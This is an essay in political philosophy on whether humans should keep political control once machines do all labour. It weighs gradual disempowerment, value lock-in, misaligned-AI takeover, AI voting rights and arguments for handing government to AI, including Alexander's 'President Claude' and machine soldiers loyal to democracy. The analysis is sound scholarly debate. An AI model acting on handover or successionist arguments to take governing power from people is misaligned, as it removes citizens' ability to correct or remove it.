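# The desirability of human political control under full automation of labour

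## What the question asks and what human control is compared with

The desirability of human political control under full automation of labour is a question in political philosophy and AI governance. The question is whether it would be good for people to keep choosing governments and policies if machines did all the work. Modern democracies developed in economies that depended on human work. Without that dependence, some familiar reasons for giving everyone a vote weaken, and there are new options for who or what could govern, including the machines.

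### Full automation, and how near it is

Full automation of labour means that machines do every job more cheaply or better than people, so that human work has almost no market value. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) used a similar definition in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked AI researchers when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone chose to use them that way. They also told respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as it does for a juror. Voters and ministers may well have the same advantage, so a country could automate all its labour and still have to decide who should govern it.

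Economists dispute whether human work would lose its value under full automation. The journalist Chris Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, reports a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages can rise forever if automation goes slowly enough, but collapse once machines can do everything. Dorrell also cites Daniel Susskind, who thinks people may go on preferring human artists, teachers and psychologists. The political question is most pressing if Korinek and Suh are right, because workers who still earn substantial wages can threaten to withhold their labour.

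No economy is close to full automation yet, but the gap is shrinking fast. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed, such as animations, floor plans and data analyses. Half of the projects had taken the professional more than 11.5 hours. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. In 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, reached 41.3% at its high effort setting, about twice the next-best model's score in the table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*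 page.

Even a score of 100% would fall short of full automation, because Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, work that involves dealing with the client, and teamwork. This rules out nursing, plumbing and most of management. Nor has AI eliminated most jobs. Companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*, but this is a small number compared with a US workforce of well over 150 million.

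Forecasts of when full automation will arrive deserve little trust. Researchers in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues gave even odds that machines would outdo people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116, though the two events are nearly identical. The Forecasting Research Institute's newer *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an expert panel's median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms professionals in non-physical jobs, assuming such AI arrives this century. The panel's definition allows the AI to cost five times as much as a person, and at that price many people would keep their jobs.

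### Control on paper and control in fact

Human political control is the power of people to choose and remove those who govern and to change policy in practice, usually through elections. People have formal control if their country holds elections and the winners take office. They have effective control only if a different vote would have led to a different policy.

Humans can hold political office without being in control. In Isaac Asimov's 1950 story "The Evitable Conflict", which Andrew Sorota retells in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, four vast computers steer the world economy while a human World Co-ordinator holds the highest office. The computers have concluded that they must stop people from making certain decisions in order to protect them from harm. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a more ordinary way this could happen.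 Elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is, and anyone who wants to check the answers needs another AI system.

Limited evidence suggests that such checking can go wrong. When the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index, it passed 17.9% of one model's projects, while human judges had passed 6.25%. The automated judge did rank the models in roughly the right order. Freelance design is very different from legislation, and AI judges may improve, but a parliament with a checker of that quality would approve nearly three times as much as it should.

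Political control is also different from freedom in one's own life. A reader commenting on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, pointed out that most people already have almost no say in the largest decisions but still run their own lives. They might conceivably be freer to do so under a state they did not control. Someone who values elections mainly because they protect private freedom therefore has to ask whether something else could protect it equally well.

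### Would it last, and would it be good?

Whether human control would survive full automation is a separate question from whether its survival would be good, because human control could be valuable but easily lost, or harmful but likely to last.

The researcher Ben Garfinkel gave an argument for expecting democracy to fail in the 2021 essay "Is Democracy a Fad?". States have existed for about five thousand years. Nearly all of them have been dictatorships, and democracy became common only in the last two hundred years. Garfinkel's explanation draws on Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's formal theory of why elites extend the vote. In this account, industrial elites needed educated workers and mass armies, so ordinary people gained leverage because they could strike or refuse to serve. Industrial elites also had less to fear from a poor majority than landowners did, because a factory is harder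 to divide than an estate.

Automation would reverse both changes. Strikes and draft resistance would achieve nothing, machines could put down protests, and a large class living on welfare payments would have good reason to vote for drastic redistribution. Garfinkel pictures democracy as belonging to a period between industrialisation and automation. He would bet against it lasting beyond that period, but he grants that the theory leaves out culture and fails to explain many cases.

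The historical half of this argument has reasonable support. Von Knebel's 2026 literature review, *Tearing at the Seams?*, finds that most European laws on universal suffrage came around the time of major wars, when rulers needed soldiers. Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main driver, but the evidence for this is largely a weak correlation between gun ownership and democracy, and people without guns can still bring down a government. Either way, automation removes the need for workers and soldiers.

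The inference from past to future is weaker, because elites may have granted the vote for one reason and leave it in place for another. The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, expects institutions and habits to last for a while after workers lose their bargaining power, and notes that redistribution kept growing even as smaller, more technical armies replaced mass ones. Leicht still expects decay eventually, as the few who own the machines forget why they shared the proceeds. By then, everyone else would have no way to force them back to the old terms.

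Kulveit and colleagues extend the worry beyond elections to gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence as machines replace people in the economy, culture and the state, without any seizure of power. They argue that these systems serve people tolerably well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems need human labour and thought. As AI takes over the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to please its citizens, as already happens in rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. Losses in one area speed up losses in the others, since firms that gain from automation can spend the gains on politics and on shaping opinion. Eventually humans can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may struggle even to survive. The scenario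 in *Gradual Disempowerment*, like several others, assumes uninterrupted technical progress, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes, but anyone who asks about full automation has already granted that assumption.

Kulveit and colleagues say they are not judging whether today's systems are ethical or just. But they call permanent disempowerment a catastrophe and consider the loss of influence enormous even if living standards hold up. These judgments about the value of human control need support beyond an account of how people might lose it.

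### The alternatives

To call human control good is to claim that it is better than whatever would replace it. The main alternatives are rule by a small group of humans, by aligned AI, by misaligned AI, or by humans and AIs together.

A small human group could take over with the help of perfectly obedient machines. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a private company that builds the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. By default, the system would serve either the chief executive or the company's governing bodies, and a chief executive with its help might outwit or ignore the board. Governments could produce the same result. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, warn of a state that uses AGI to watch and control everyone, and of the opposite failure, a state too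 weak to restrain private actors who have their own AGI.

An aligned AI is an AI system that reliably pursues the goals someone has set for it, so it matters whose goals they are. An AI aligned with a dictator's goals is the dictator's instrument. Rule by aligned AI is a separate alternative to human control only if the goals are the public's or come from some fair account of everyone's interests. A handover means putting AI systems in positions of government because this is expected to serve people, and its merits became openly disputed in 2026. Successionism is the more radical view that AIs should replace humans as rulers even if this harms human interests. An essay in the Forethought newsletter defends handing decisions to AIs partly because, on several plausible views, a system of government is only as good as its decisions, whether or not the public had a say in them.

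A misaligned AI pursues goals that nobody chose for it. It might come to power suddenly or through gradual human disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues imagine ending in a state that manages its people as a nuisance, under laws they cannot understand. Hardly anyone would choose rule by such an AI, but it belongs in the comparison because people who believe they are installing an aligned system may be mistaken.

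Shared rule covers very different arrangements. Each citizen might have an AI delegate that votes or negotiates on their behalf, which stays fairly close to present democracy because every vote still belongs to a person. Or AIs might hold political rights of their own, as the Forethought essay suggests, perhaps with humans keeping the resources nearest to them and a say in the decisions they care about most. Because software is easy to copy, humans could soon be a small minority if each AI had one vote.

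### One vote, several verdicts

Suppose a fully automated country votes on how heavily to tax the income from machines, with the proceeds going to all citizens in equal shares. The country needs the money because most of the revenue from taxes on employment would disappear with the jobs. By Dorrell's figures, those taxes made up just over 67% of US government revenue in 2024. But taxing capital can be costly. Dorrell cites researchers at the International Monetary Fund who modelled a 15% tax on capital income in the UK. Many households gained, but the income lost across all households was more than twice the revenue raised.

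To illustrate the comparison with invented numbers, suppose the machines earn 100 units a year per citizen when untaxed, and nearly all of it goes to a few owners. A 50% tax discourages investment, so that income falls to 80 and each citizen receives 40. A 75% tax cuts income to 40, and each citizen receives 30. The voters choose 75% because they resent the owners and understand little about how investment works.

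The same mistaken vote can leave citizens better or worse off, depending on what it is compared with. An AI that aimed to raise ordinary citizens' incomes would have picked 50%, so compared with that AI, the vote left each citizen 10 units worse off. Compared with a small group that owns the machines and gives each citizen only 5 units, the vote left each citizen 25 units better off. A misaligned AI might hand out nothing. Under shared rule, AIs with votes might claim part of the income for themselves, and whether that counts as a loss depends on whether AIs have interests that matter.

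In practice, nobody could be sure of getting the replacement they picked from this list. Suppose giving up the vote leads to the citizens' AI with probability *p* and otherwise to the small group. Citizens then gain on average only if 40*p* + 5(1 − *p*) is greater than 30, which requires *p* to be above about 71%. The threshold depends on the numbers used, but the worse the bad outcome is, the more confident citizens need to be of getting the good one. They need to be more confident still if nobody can reverse the choice.

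### What makes an electorate good

The voters in the example were wrong about investment, but electorates can fail in other ways. Electorate quality is how well voters know the facts, reason about them, and care about what matters, including the interests of those who cannot vote.

In the tax vote, knowledge means knowing who owns the machines, what they earn and what happened when taxes last went up. Reasoning is how voters use those facts. They may know that investment fell after the last increase but still blame foreigners, because they dislike the owners and want the tax to work. Values are separate from both, since a well-informed electorate that reasons well might still choose a 50% tax and keep all the revenue at home, leaving nothing for people in poorer countries whose labour has also become worthless and who have no machines to tax. Leicht notes that present institutions have no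 mechanism for redistribution on that scale across borders.

Fixing one of these weaknesses may not fix the others. An AI adviser that gave every voter accurate figures would make voters better informed but not generous, and could help a callous majority get what it wants more efficiently. The same tests apply to the alternatives. A small ruling group may know more and reason better than the public but care about far fewer people.

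The more beings human control would exclude, the more the comparison depends on value judgments. The Forethought essay argues that if humans stay in charge, they may well exclude far more digital minds (AI systems with experiences and interests of their own) than there are humans. The force of this objection depends on whether such minds would exist, whether AI rulers would treat them any better, and which beings' interests ought to count. Better information about taxes or investment would not settle those questions.

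## Ethical arguments about which outcomes should count

People can agree on what a vote led to and still disagree about whether it went well. The vote for a 75% tax on machine income left each citizen 10 units worse off than a 50% tax, which would have paid out more. Someone who cares about citizens' incomes will call this a moderate loss. For people in poorer countries, the two rates were equally useless, because neither sent any money abroad. Someone who believes that people have a right to govern themselves may accept the loss for the sake of that right.

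There are at least five accounts of what makes a collective outcome good: material security and fair shares for people now alive, the avoidance of irreversible disasters, the best possible use of the vast resources of the future, the interests of everyone affected whether or not they can vote, and self-government itself. Few people hold only one of these views, but the weight they give to each affects who they think should rule and how good they think voters need to be.

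### Material security and fair shares

Most adults live on income from work, their own or a relative's. Full automation would take that income away while making society far richer, so any remaining poverty would come from how people divided the output. An extra unit of income does much more for someone with nothing than for an owner of machines. People with different theories of welfare can agree on this because, as Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) point out in *No Easy Eutopia*, money, health and education help people on all the main theories, at least under present conditions.

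The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib expect voters to insist on sharing the output. In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), a defence of markets and democracy for the far future, they argue that voters do not want to starve and that most of the population would demand redistribution, whereas today the demand comes mainly from a poorer minority. If the transfers were large, ordinary people would remain the economy's main customers, and machines would keep producing what people wanted.

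The usual reason to care about votes, for someone who cares about living standards, is that they let people rely on their income in future years. Citizens with effective political control can remove a government that cuts their payments. A benevolent dictator could hand out the same income, but people would have to hope that he continued to do so.

People may find it harder to agree on what counts as a fair share than to agree to share at all. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, compared people on a fixed basic income to baby birds calling for food, where whatever one gets, another loses. Each group would have a reason to argue that other people's ways of life deserve less support. Duvenaud grants that citizens could also campaign together for a larger total. But nobody could claim to have earned a bigger share,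 so voters would need another idea of fairness, such as one that allowed for a disabled person's higher costs.

On this account, voters need only notice whether their lives are getting better or worse, avoid taxing the machines so heavily that everyone ends up worse off, and refrain from cheating minorities out of their share.

### Catastrophe and value lock-in

A later government can repeal a bad tax, but human extinction is permanent, and a tyranny run by machines might last nearly as long. In "AGI and Lock-In" (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI would make it technically possible to keep one set of values in power for a very long time, which is called value lock-in. Human regimes change partly because rulers die and their successors want different things. But engineers can copy an AI exactly and check each copy against the original, so a regime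 staffed by AIs could keep the same goals for as long as it could maintain its hardware.

Anyone who is unsure what a good society looks like has a reason to avoid irreversible outcomes, and elections are well suited to this. Goldstein and Salib, drawing on Karl Popper, defend democracy as a way to correct errors, because voters can notice that things are going badly and remove the people in charge without knowing the best policy in advance. They expect error correction to become more valuable because policy will be more uncertain and dictators may live much longer.

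Preventing irreversible mistakes can itself take a dangerous amount of power. Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity is safe from disaster and works out what to aim for before doing anything permanent. Goldstein and Salib point out that an economy growing at 3% a year becomes roughly 360 times larger in 200 years. For humanity to spend two centuries preparing for changes of that size, someone would have to stop them from happening in the meantime. A superintelligent AI might complete the reflection in an hour, but people would then either have to obey its conclusions or be free to ignore them, in which case it might persuade very few.

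Goldstein and Salib also doubt that lock-in is likely. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, but no such institution has ever existed. Liberal democracies have elections, separated powers and individual rights partly to stop one from forming. It is also unclear why rival groups would agree to create one.

The historical point is weak, since the original argument is that AI would make something possible for the first time. Elections protect against lock-in only while they continue, and a ruler whose machines had replaced soldiers and officials would not need the rival groups to agree. Goldstein and Salib seem to take this seriously elsewhere. The summary of their interview on Forethought's *Liberalism Forever* podcast episode includes the danger that loyal AI armies and bureaucrats could make autocracy more competitive.

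Majorities can also lock in decisions, for better or worse. Goldstein and Salib themselves want constitutions to stop ordinary majorities from changing some rules about AI voters, a mild form of lock-in. A reasonable aim is therefore to make very few things permanent and to choose them carefully. Voters would have to turn down a leader who offered prosperity in exchange for emergency powers and leave their opponents a real chance of winning later, both of which require patience more than expertise.

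### Vast resources and a narrow target

On some views, a society could be safe, fair and rich and still achieve only a small fraction of the value it could have. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that unless people deliberately aim for the best outcomes, very few of the futures they might reach would be "mostly-great". They define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and a mostly-great future as one worth at least half as much. They assign extinction a value of zero and use gambles to compare other futures. A future is worth less than half of the best feasible one if an even gamble between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than having that future for certain.

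Their test case is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live in freedom and peace, on an Earth whose nature has recovered, with very little animal suffering. This future could fall far short of the best one possible, even though it sounds close to ideal. About 20 billion galaxies may be within reach, and if value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, even a flourishing civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. If the best experiences are also far better than ordinary good ones, most ways of using a galaxy would produce only a small fraction of the value it could.

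Moorhouse and MacAskill add a simple model in which value is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Suppose there are five, each scored between 0 and 1. A future that scores 0.9 on four of them and 0.1 on the fifth averages 0.74, but its value is only 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.07. If the factors are independent and every score is equally likely, the expected value is (½)⁵, or about 0.03, while a future at the 99.9th percentile reaches 0.48. One serious mistake, such as mistreating the digital minds that make up most of the population, could eliminate almost all of a future's value.

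A natural reply is that value levels off, so that a large enough utopia is about as good as a gigantic one. Moorhouse and MacAskill answer that this rarely helps. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which may contain countless other civilisations, humanity's contribution is too small to bring the total noticeably closer to it, so additional resources keep adding value at a steady rate. If the ceiling applies only to humanity's contribution, the result depends on how good and bad are combined. If they are counted separately, a single star system's worth of suffering can keep a civilisation spread over billions of galaxies below the halfway mark. Subtracting the bad from the good first makes a mostly-great future easier to reach, but it has the strange consequence that a million galaxies of happiness and a million of misery would cancel out, and adding one utopian star system would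 make the whole future mostly great.

The argument's point about scale is stronger than its point about multiplying factors. The factors in the model are independent by assumption, but a society wise enough to get one moral question right would probably do well on others too, which would raise the average. Accepting the conclusion also means accepting that a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction is better than the certainty of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that this is not intuitive. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse added that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best need not be barren. Our own world without its suffering might be such a future.

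Goldstein and Salib reply that it is more useful to look for institutions that keep finding improvements than to describe the best end state. Nobody in the nineteenth century could have planned for a coal miner's descendants to operate ultrasound machines, but markets and elections led to that outcome anyway. They compare two strategies. In one, a small group with good morals seizes power, with a 20% chance of reaching a future worth 50% of the maximum. In the other, liberal institutions reach 45% for certain. The seizure is worth 10% on average (0.2 × 50%), so the liberal strategy is much better, even though it achieves less than half of the maximum.

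The arithmetic is right, but it relies on an assumption about how much liberal institutions achieve, which Moorhouse and MacAskill dispute. If liberal institutions reached only 5%, the same seizure would look twice as good. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives MacAskill's estimate that the future's expected value, if humanity survives, is 5–10% of what it could be. This gives little support to a coup, however, because Goldstein and Salib stipulate that their conspirators have good morals, and real ones might fail in ways far worse than extinction. Both sides can judge institutions by their expected results and still disagree about what those results are.

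If only a narrow range of outcomes counts as good, people probably have to aim for one to reach it, and *Convergence and Compromise* finds little reason to expect most people to do so. People agree today on health and wealth largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. Further moral reflection could drive their views apart, just as two people who set out from the same spot are still close after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles. Great wealth has also not made people especially altruistic. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return.

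Forethought is more hopeful about trade between people with different values. A majority content with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way could leave the other galaxies to a minority that wanted to fill them with happy lives, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. The possibility of such trades is a reason to spread power widely, because a small ruling group is less likely to include anyone with the right values. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* tentatively reaches the same conclusion for things that many people want for moral reasons but would each prefer others to fund. However, people could extort resources by threatening to create what others most want to prevent, and a majority could ban the things a minority values most.

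So voters could promote what this account values by developing unusual moral insight and acting on it, though that seems a lot to hope for. They could also leave room for minorities who have that insight, which requires tolerance and enforceable agreements.

### Does anyone in power have to care about the good?

Goldstein and Salib's confidence in institutions conflicts with the view of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), Carlsmith assumes that good futures require agents who care about good things to hold at least some power, though he calls the assumption "not obvious". These agents need not do any work themselves. A parent who hires a guard for a child decides the purpose of the guard's work, and people might direct an economy of machines in the same way.

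Carlsmith worries about competition. He imagines "locust-like" agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. When they reach a new galaxy, they burn it to get to the next one slightly sooner. A civilisation that stops to do something worthwhile with its galaxy may fall behind, and it cannot negotiate an end to the race because the locusts want only growth. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require limits on this kind of competition, despite the danger of giving anyone the power to impose them. He allows that a locust world might not be worthless, since building spaceships takes intelligence, and consciousness may come with intelligence.

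Goldstein and Salib argue that markets raise welfare even when everyone in them is selfish, and that for the same reason value lock-in might do little harm as long as the people with the fixed values take part in efficient, democratically governed markets. They rely on the fundamental theorems of welfare economics. Under these theorems, a competitive market without failures such as monopoly or pollution reaches an outcome in which nobody can gain unless someone else loses, and a government can reach any such outcome by redistributing wealth first. However, gaining here means getting more of what one prefers.

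Suppose a company creates a billion digital workers that want nothing except to sort data, and gives them data to sort. If welfare means satisfied preferences, the workers are doing very well. If it means pleasant experience and the workers feel nothing, they have no welfare. If it includes friendship and knowledge, they lack most of what makes a life good. The company has no commercial reason to find out which theory is right, and the workers will never complain. Somebody with power would have to care about the answer, as Carlsmith assumes. Goldstein and Salib accept that if welfare consists of things such as pleasure, art or friendship, efficient markets may not promote it, and lock-in becomes more worrying.

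The dispute therefore depends mainly on whether welfare means satisfied preferences. If it does, selfish voters who keep markets and elections working well may be enough; otherwise, at least some people with power have to want the right things. Even on the preference theory, markets leave some welfare out, because they respond to preferences backed by money. Forethought notes that self-interest made humanity rich because both sides of a trade can gain, but nobody profits from creating a happy person who will give nothing in return.

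Carlsmith's assumption does not favour humans in particular, because an AI that cared about the right things would satisfy it and a callous human electorate would not.

### Those who have no vote

Pain is just as bad for someone who cannot vote. Future people, foreigners, animals and any conscious AIs can suffer from decisions they have no say in, and together they may far outnumber the electorate. Factory farms already slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year.

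Past moral progress may not extend to groups with little power to press their own case. Forethought points out that oppressed groups won better treatment largely by speaking for themselves, through protests, strikes and movements. Chickens and people who do not yet exist cannot do this. Companies could design digital minds that never complain and even enjoy their servitude, but creating them may still be wrong. People in poorer countries would no longer be able to strike, so they would have little besides moral appeals to persuade a rich electorate to share its money.

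If all AIs could vote, they could soon outnumber human voters. Goldstein and Salib also warn that anyone rich enough could manufacture voters who shared their opinions. Their proposed remedies include denying votes to AIs that merely do their owner's bidding, capping AIs' combined share of the vote, and limiting how fast AIs may reproduce. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that treating digital minds as property could be a moral disaster, but that giving them full voting rights could end human influence altogether, and with it whatever is distinctively valuable about human values.

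Voters can protect the interests of those who have no vote, as laws against cruelty do for animals. Long lives might make voters care more about the distant future, since someone who expects to live for a thousand years has selfish reasons to do so. This would help the unborn less, because they would gain mostly where long-lived people invested in things that everyone can use, such as new technology. In *The Freedom of Future People*, Schmidt defends some limits on the freedom of people now alive to secure that of later generations, for example in climate policy, but argues that what promotes one kind of freedom usually promotes the other.

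Duvenaud offers a more general defence of human control in the interview with Wiblin. He imagines a future in which a family's acre of land could support millions of digital beings, and the machines running the economy see the family as selfish. He argues that people should stay in charge anyway, because they can then decide what deserves the resources, and may choose to create those beings if that seems best. Wiblin objects that if some things are valuable whatever anyone thinks, AIs might pursue them without human approval, and the result could still be good. Duvenaud, who believes humans determine what is valuable, considers this an odd corner case.

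His defence is strong only if the people in charge would listen to arguments about outsiders and act on them. This account is therefore the hardest for voters to satisfy, because it requires generosity towards beings who cannot reward or punish them. Surveys can measure how far people extend that generosity to AIs now, but not how they would vote once it required large sacrifices.

### Self-government as good in itself

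A sufficiently wise and kind ruler could in principle produce every outcome described so far, except where people value making the decisions themselves. Some philosophers think something would still be missing. Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997) and *On the People's Terms* (2012), defines freedom as the absence of domination, so a slave whose master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. States also have power over their citizens, but in Pettit's view this power does not dominate citizens who share equally in controlling it.

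By Pettit's standard, a kindly AI government that nobody could remove would resemble the kindly master. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2024) uses the same idea and distinguishes domination from losing the capacity to build a good life and from humanity losing influence over where civilisation goes. Bales also remarks that a cruel dictator's loss of control differs from the loss of democratic control. Pettit's argument therefore supports equal control and gives no reason to prefer a human tyrant to an AI.

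In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund accepts that some people judge political questions better than others, but denies that this entitles them to rule. A doctor who knows what someone should eat has no right to force them to eat it. Estlund argues that political authority must have a justification that every reasonable point of view can accept, and that reasonable people will disagree about who the experts are. He adds that even if educated people vote better in some respects, they may share hidden biases that do more harm than their education does good.

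AI challenges this argument. Citizens can reasonably suspect hidden biases in a system that a company trained in secret. They would have less reason for suspicion after fifty years of excellent, openly tested decisions, and at some point continued refusal might become unreasonable. Estlund could still answer that a record of good advice justifies listening to an adviser but is not enough to justify obedience.

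Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, doubt that the people have a single will that an AI could discover and carry out. Opinions depend on how a question is asked and on whether people have thought it over with others, so no collective will exists independently of the procedure for forming it. They recommend using AI summaries of public opinion to help citizens decide what to do, but warn against making the summaries binding.

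Richard Arneson rejects this approach. In "Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just" (2004) and later work, he argues that a vote is a small share of power over other people, and that nobody has a basic right to such power, so it must be justified by its results. On his view, the just system is whichever best protects people's rights and wellbeing over the long run, and he defends democracy only to the extent that it does this. In the tax example, the 75% majority took 10 units from every citizen, including those who had voted for 50%. It seems strange to tell the minority that they are freer because they had an equal chance to influence the result.

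Pettit's defenders can reply that somebody has to set the tax, and that an equal say at least prevents any citizen from being subject to another. But if only equality mattered, a coin toss would do as well. Estlund makes this point and requires democracy to perform better than random choice. If results also matter, self-government is one good among several, and a large enough difference in outcomes could outweigh it. Self-government matters most to the choice when an AI government would do only slightly better, and much less if the alternative to AI rule were famine.

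Voters can govern themselves without judging policy as well as a machine does. They need to take part, understand enough to know what they are choosing, and treat opponents as equals after defeating them.

### Votes when nobody works

People have often linked the right to vote to economic contribution. John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), wanted to deny the vote to anyone living on poor relief, and thought that people who paid no taxes would vote to spend other people's money too freely. Britain barred recipients of poor relief from voting until 1918. In a country where most people lived on payments from machine income, Mill's rule would leave the vote mainly to the owners of the machines.

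Mill's worry about incentives is reasonable, as the 75% tax shows, but contribution is a poor basis for the vote. Democracies do not take the vote away from pensioners or people too disabled to work. If work did earn the vote, machines in a fully automated economy would have the best claim to it.

A better basis for the claim to an equal vote is that the state makes and enforces laws that most people have no practical way to escape. Automation would strengthen this claim, because people whose whole income came from the government would be more exposed to its decisions than workers are now. Judith Shklar argued in *American Citizenship* (1991) that Americans have treated voting and earning as the two marks of full social standing. With earning gone, an equal vote would be the main one left. But a government that pays everyone could threaten to stop paying its opponents, which is an old danger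 of dependence. Protecting equal votes would then require a secret ballot and an income that no official could take away.

People can have a moral claim without being able to enforce it, and some fear that a state living on AI profits could ignore its citizens. Goldstein and Salib argue that such a state would still need the private owners of the AIs, who could refuse to pay taxes or shut down production. This leverage could replace the power to strike if most citizens owned some of the machines, but if only a few people owned them, only those few would have it.

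Equal votes for people who do no work are easy to justify, and the best justification is that these people are subject to the law. But this justification may also extend to AIs, which is awkward for defenders of purely human control. An AI that had its own interests and had to obey human laws would have a similar claim to a say in them.

| What makes the outcome good | Strongest reason for human control | Strongest reason against it |
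|---|---|---|
| Material security and fair shares for living people | Citizens can remove a government that cuts their income | Ill-informed voters may choose policies that leave everyone poorer |
| Avoiding catastrophe and value lock-in | Elections let people remove bad rulers and reverse mistakes | Voters may hand over emergency powers or entrench bad policies themselves |
| Using vast future resources for what is most valuable | Spreading power widely makes it likelier that someone with the right values can bargain for them | Most voters may never aim at the best outcomes, and majorities may ban them |
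| The interests of those without a vote | People who stay in charge can still extend their concern to others, and a replacement might care even less | Voters gain by ignoring beings who cannot vote, strike or complain |
| Self-government as good in itself | An equal share in control keeps citizens from living at a ruler's mercy, however kind the ruler | A vote is power over others, and bad results may outweigh the value of sharing it |

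## Thought experiments about handing government to AI

In October 2026 the essayist Scott Alexander published "Against Against Handover", which describes five hypothetical ways of putting AI systems into government. Alexander thought critics were confusing handover with successionism. He considered successionism a disaster, but found it plausible that aligned AIs in positions of control would serve human interests well.

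Many people who build AI seem to agree with him. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that people in San Francisco's AI industry often describe rule by a benevolent machine as one of the better outcomes, some of them with resignation. She estimates that 30–40% of the AI safety community outside the AI companies, and a larger share of people in core roles inside them, hold some version of this view, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: 'Handoverism'*. Teslo had lived in the city for three weeks, so this is only an impression. But Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called the view "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles", according to NDTV Profit.

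Alexander starts from the liberal view that government exists to help people pursue their own aims. It supplies order, coordination and redistribution, much as a contractor supplies rubbish collection. If robots collected rubbish more safely than people, a city would use robots, and he sees no reason to treat legislators or presidents differently. He suspects that resistance to AI government comes from the nationalist idea that a leader embodies the people and so must be one of them.

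Comparing the state to a service provider works for much of what governments do, such as paying pensions, but less well for the highest level of government. A city can dismiss its rubbish contractor, and the contractor does not command the police. A government decides which services to provide and can use force against people who object, so it matters a great deal whether citizens can still remove it. People can want to keep those powers for themselves without being nationalists, as the philosophical defences of self-government show.

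### Soldiers loyal to democracy

Alexander calls his weakest proposal "Kemalist AI", after the Turkish army, which saw itself as the guardian of Mustafa Kemal Atatürk's secular republic. Under it, humans keep every political office, but AIs replace the soldiers. Like Garfinkel, he expects automation to remove the workers and soldiers who now keep would-be tyrants in check by refusing to cooperate.

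He then considers who might command a machine army. A president with sole command could stage a coup at any moment. If the president, the speaker of the House of Representatives and the military chiefs all had to approve each order, they could agree to rule together as an oligarchy. A country could require 51% of voters to approve every order with private digital keys, but Alexander doubts that anyone would set this up. That leaves machine soldiers loyal to democracy itself. He admits that this is already a form of handover, though he thinks the main difference from relying on human soldiers is that it is more final.

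The human weakness at issue is the ambition of people in office, and the risk it poses adds up over time. Alexander points out that a dictator has to win only once, so defenders of freedom have to win every time. If the chance of a successful coup were 1% a year, the chance of at least one in a century would be about 63%.

Voters keep all their formal powers under this proposal, and they may even gain some effective control, because whoever won an election could count on taking office. But they lose the final say on what democracy requires. Suppose a parliament postpones an election for a year because of an epidemic, and the judges of the highest court split evenly over whether it may do so. The soldiers would still have to obey one side or the other. Turkey's experience is discouraging. Its army overthrew an elected government in 1960, and the new regime hanged the former prime minister,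 Adnan Menderes, the following year.

Human soldiers disagree with one another, and a coup can fail when some units stay in their barracks. A million copies of one AI would probably all reach the same conclusion, right or wrong. An army of several independently trained systems would be safer in this respect, unless their developers had all made the same mistake.

### An AI president

Loyal soldiers would protect even a crook who won an election. Alexander imagines unscrupulous politicians using AI-written propaganda to frighten people into voting for them. Once elected, the politicians give most of the world's future wealth to their friends and keep everyone else quiet with food and entertainment. In his second proposal, "President Claude", a constitutional amendment lets an AI run for president against human candidates.

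Alexander asks readers to picture a ballot with four well-known American politicians and a perfectly aligned future version of Anthropic's Claude. The AI is cleverer than its rivals, cannot lie and wants nothing for itself. It consults people who know more than it does, and it has sensible views about when to follow public opinion and when to use its own judgment. Its policies are closer to the reader's than any other candidate's. He expects readers to look for a hidden flaw, and replies that machines can lack human failings, just as a machine can cut a straighter edge than any carpenter.

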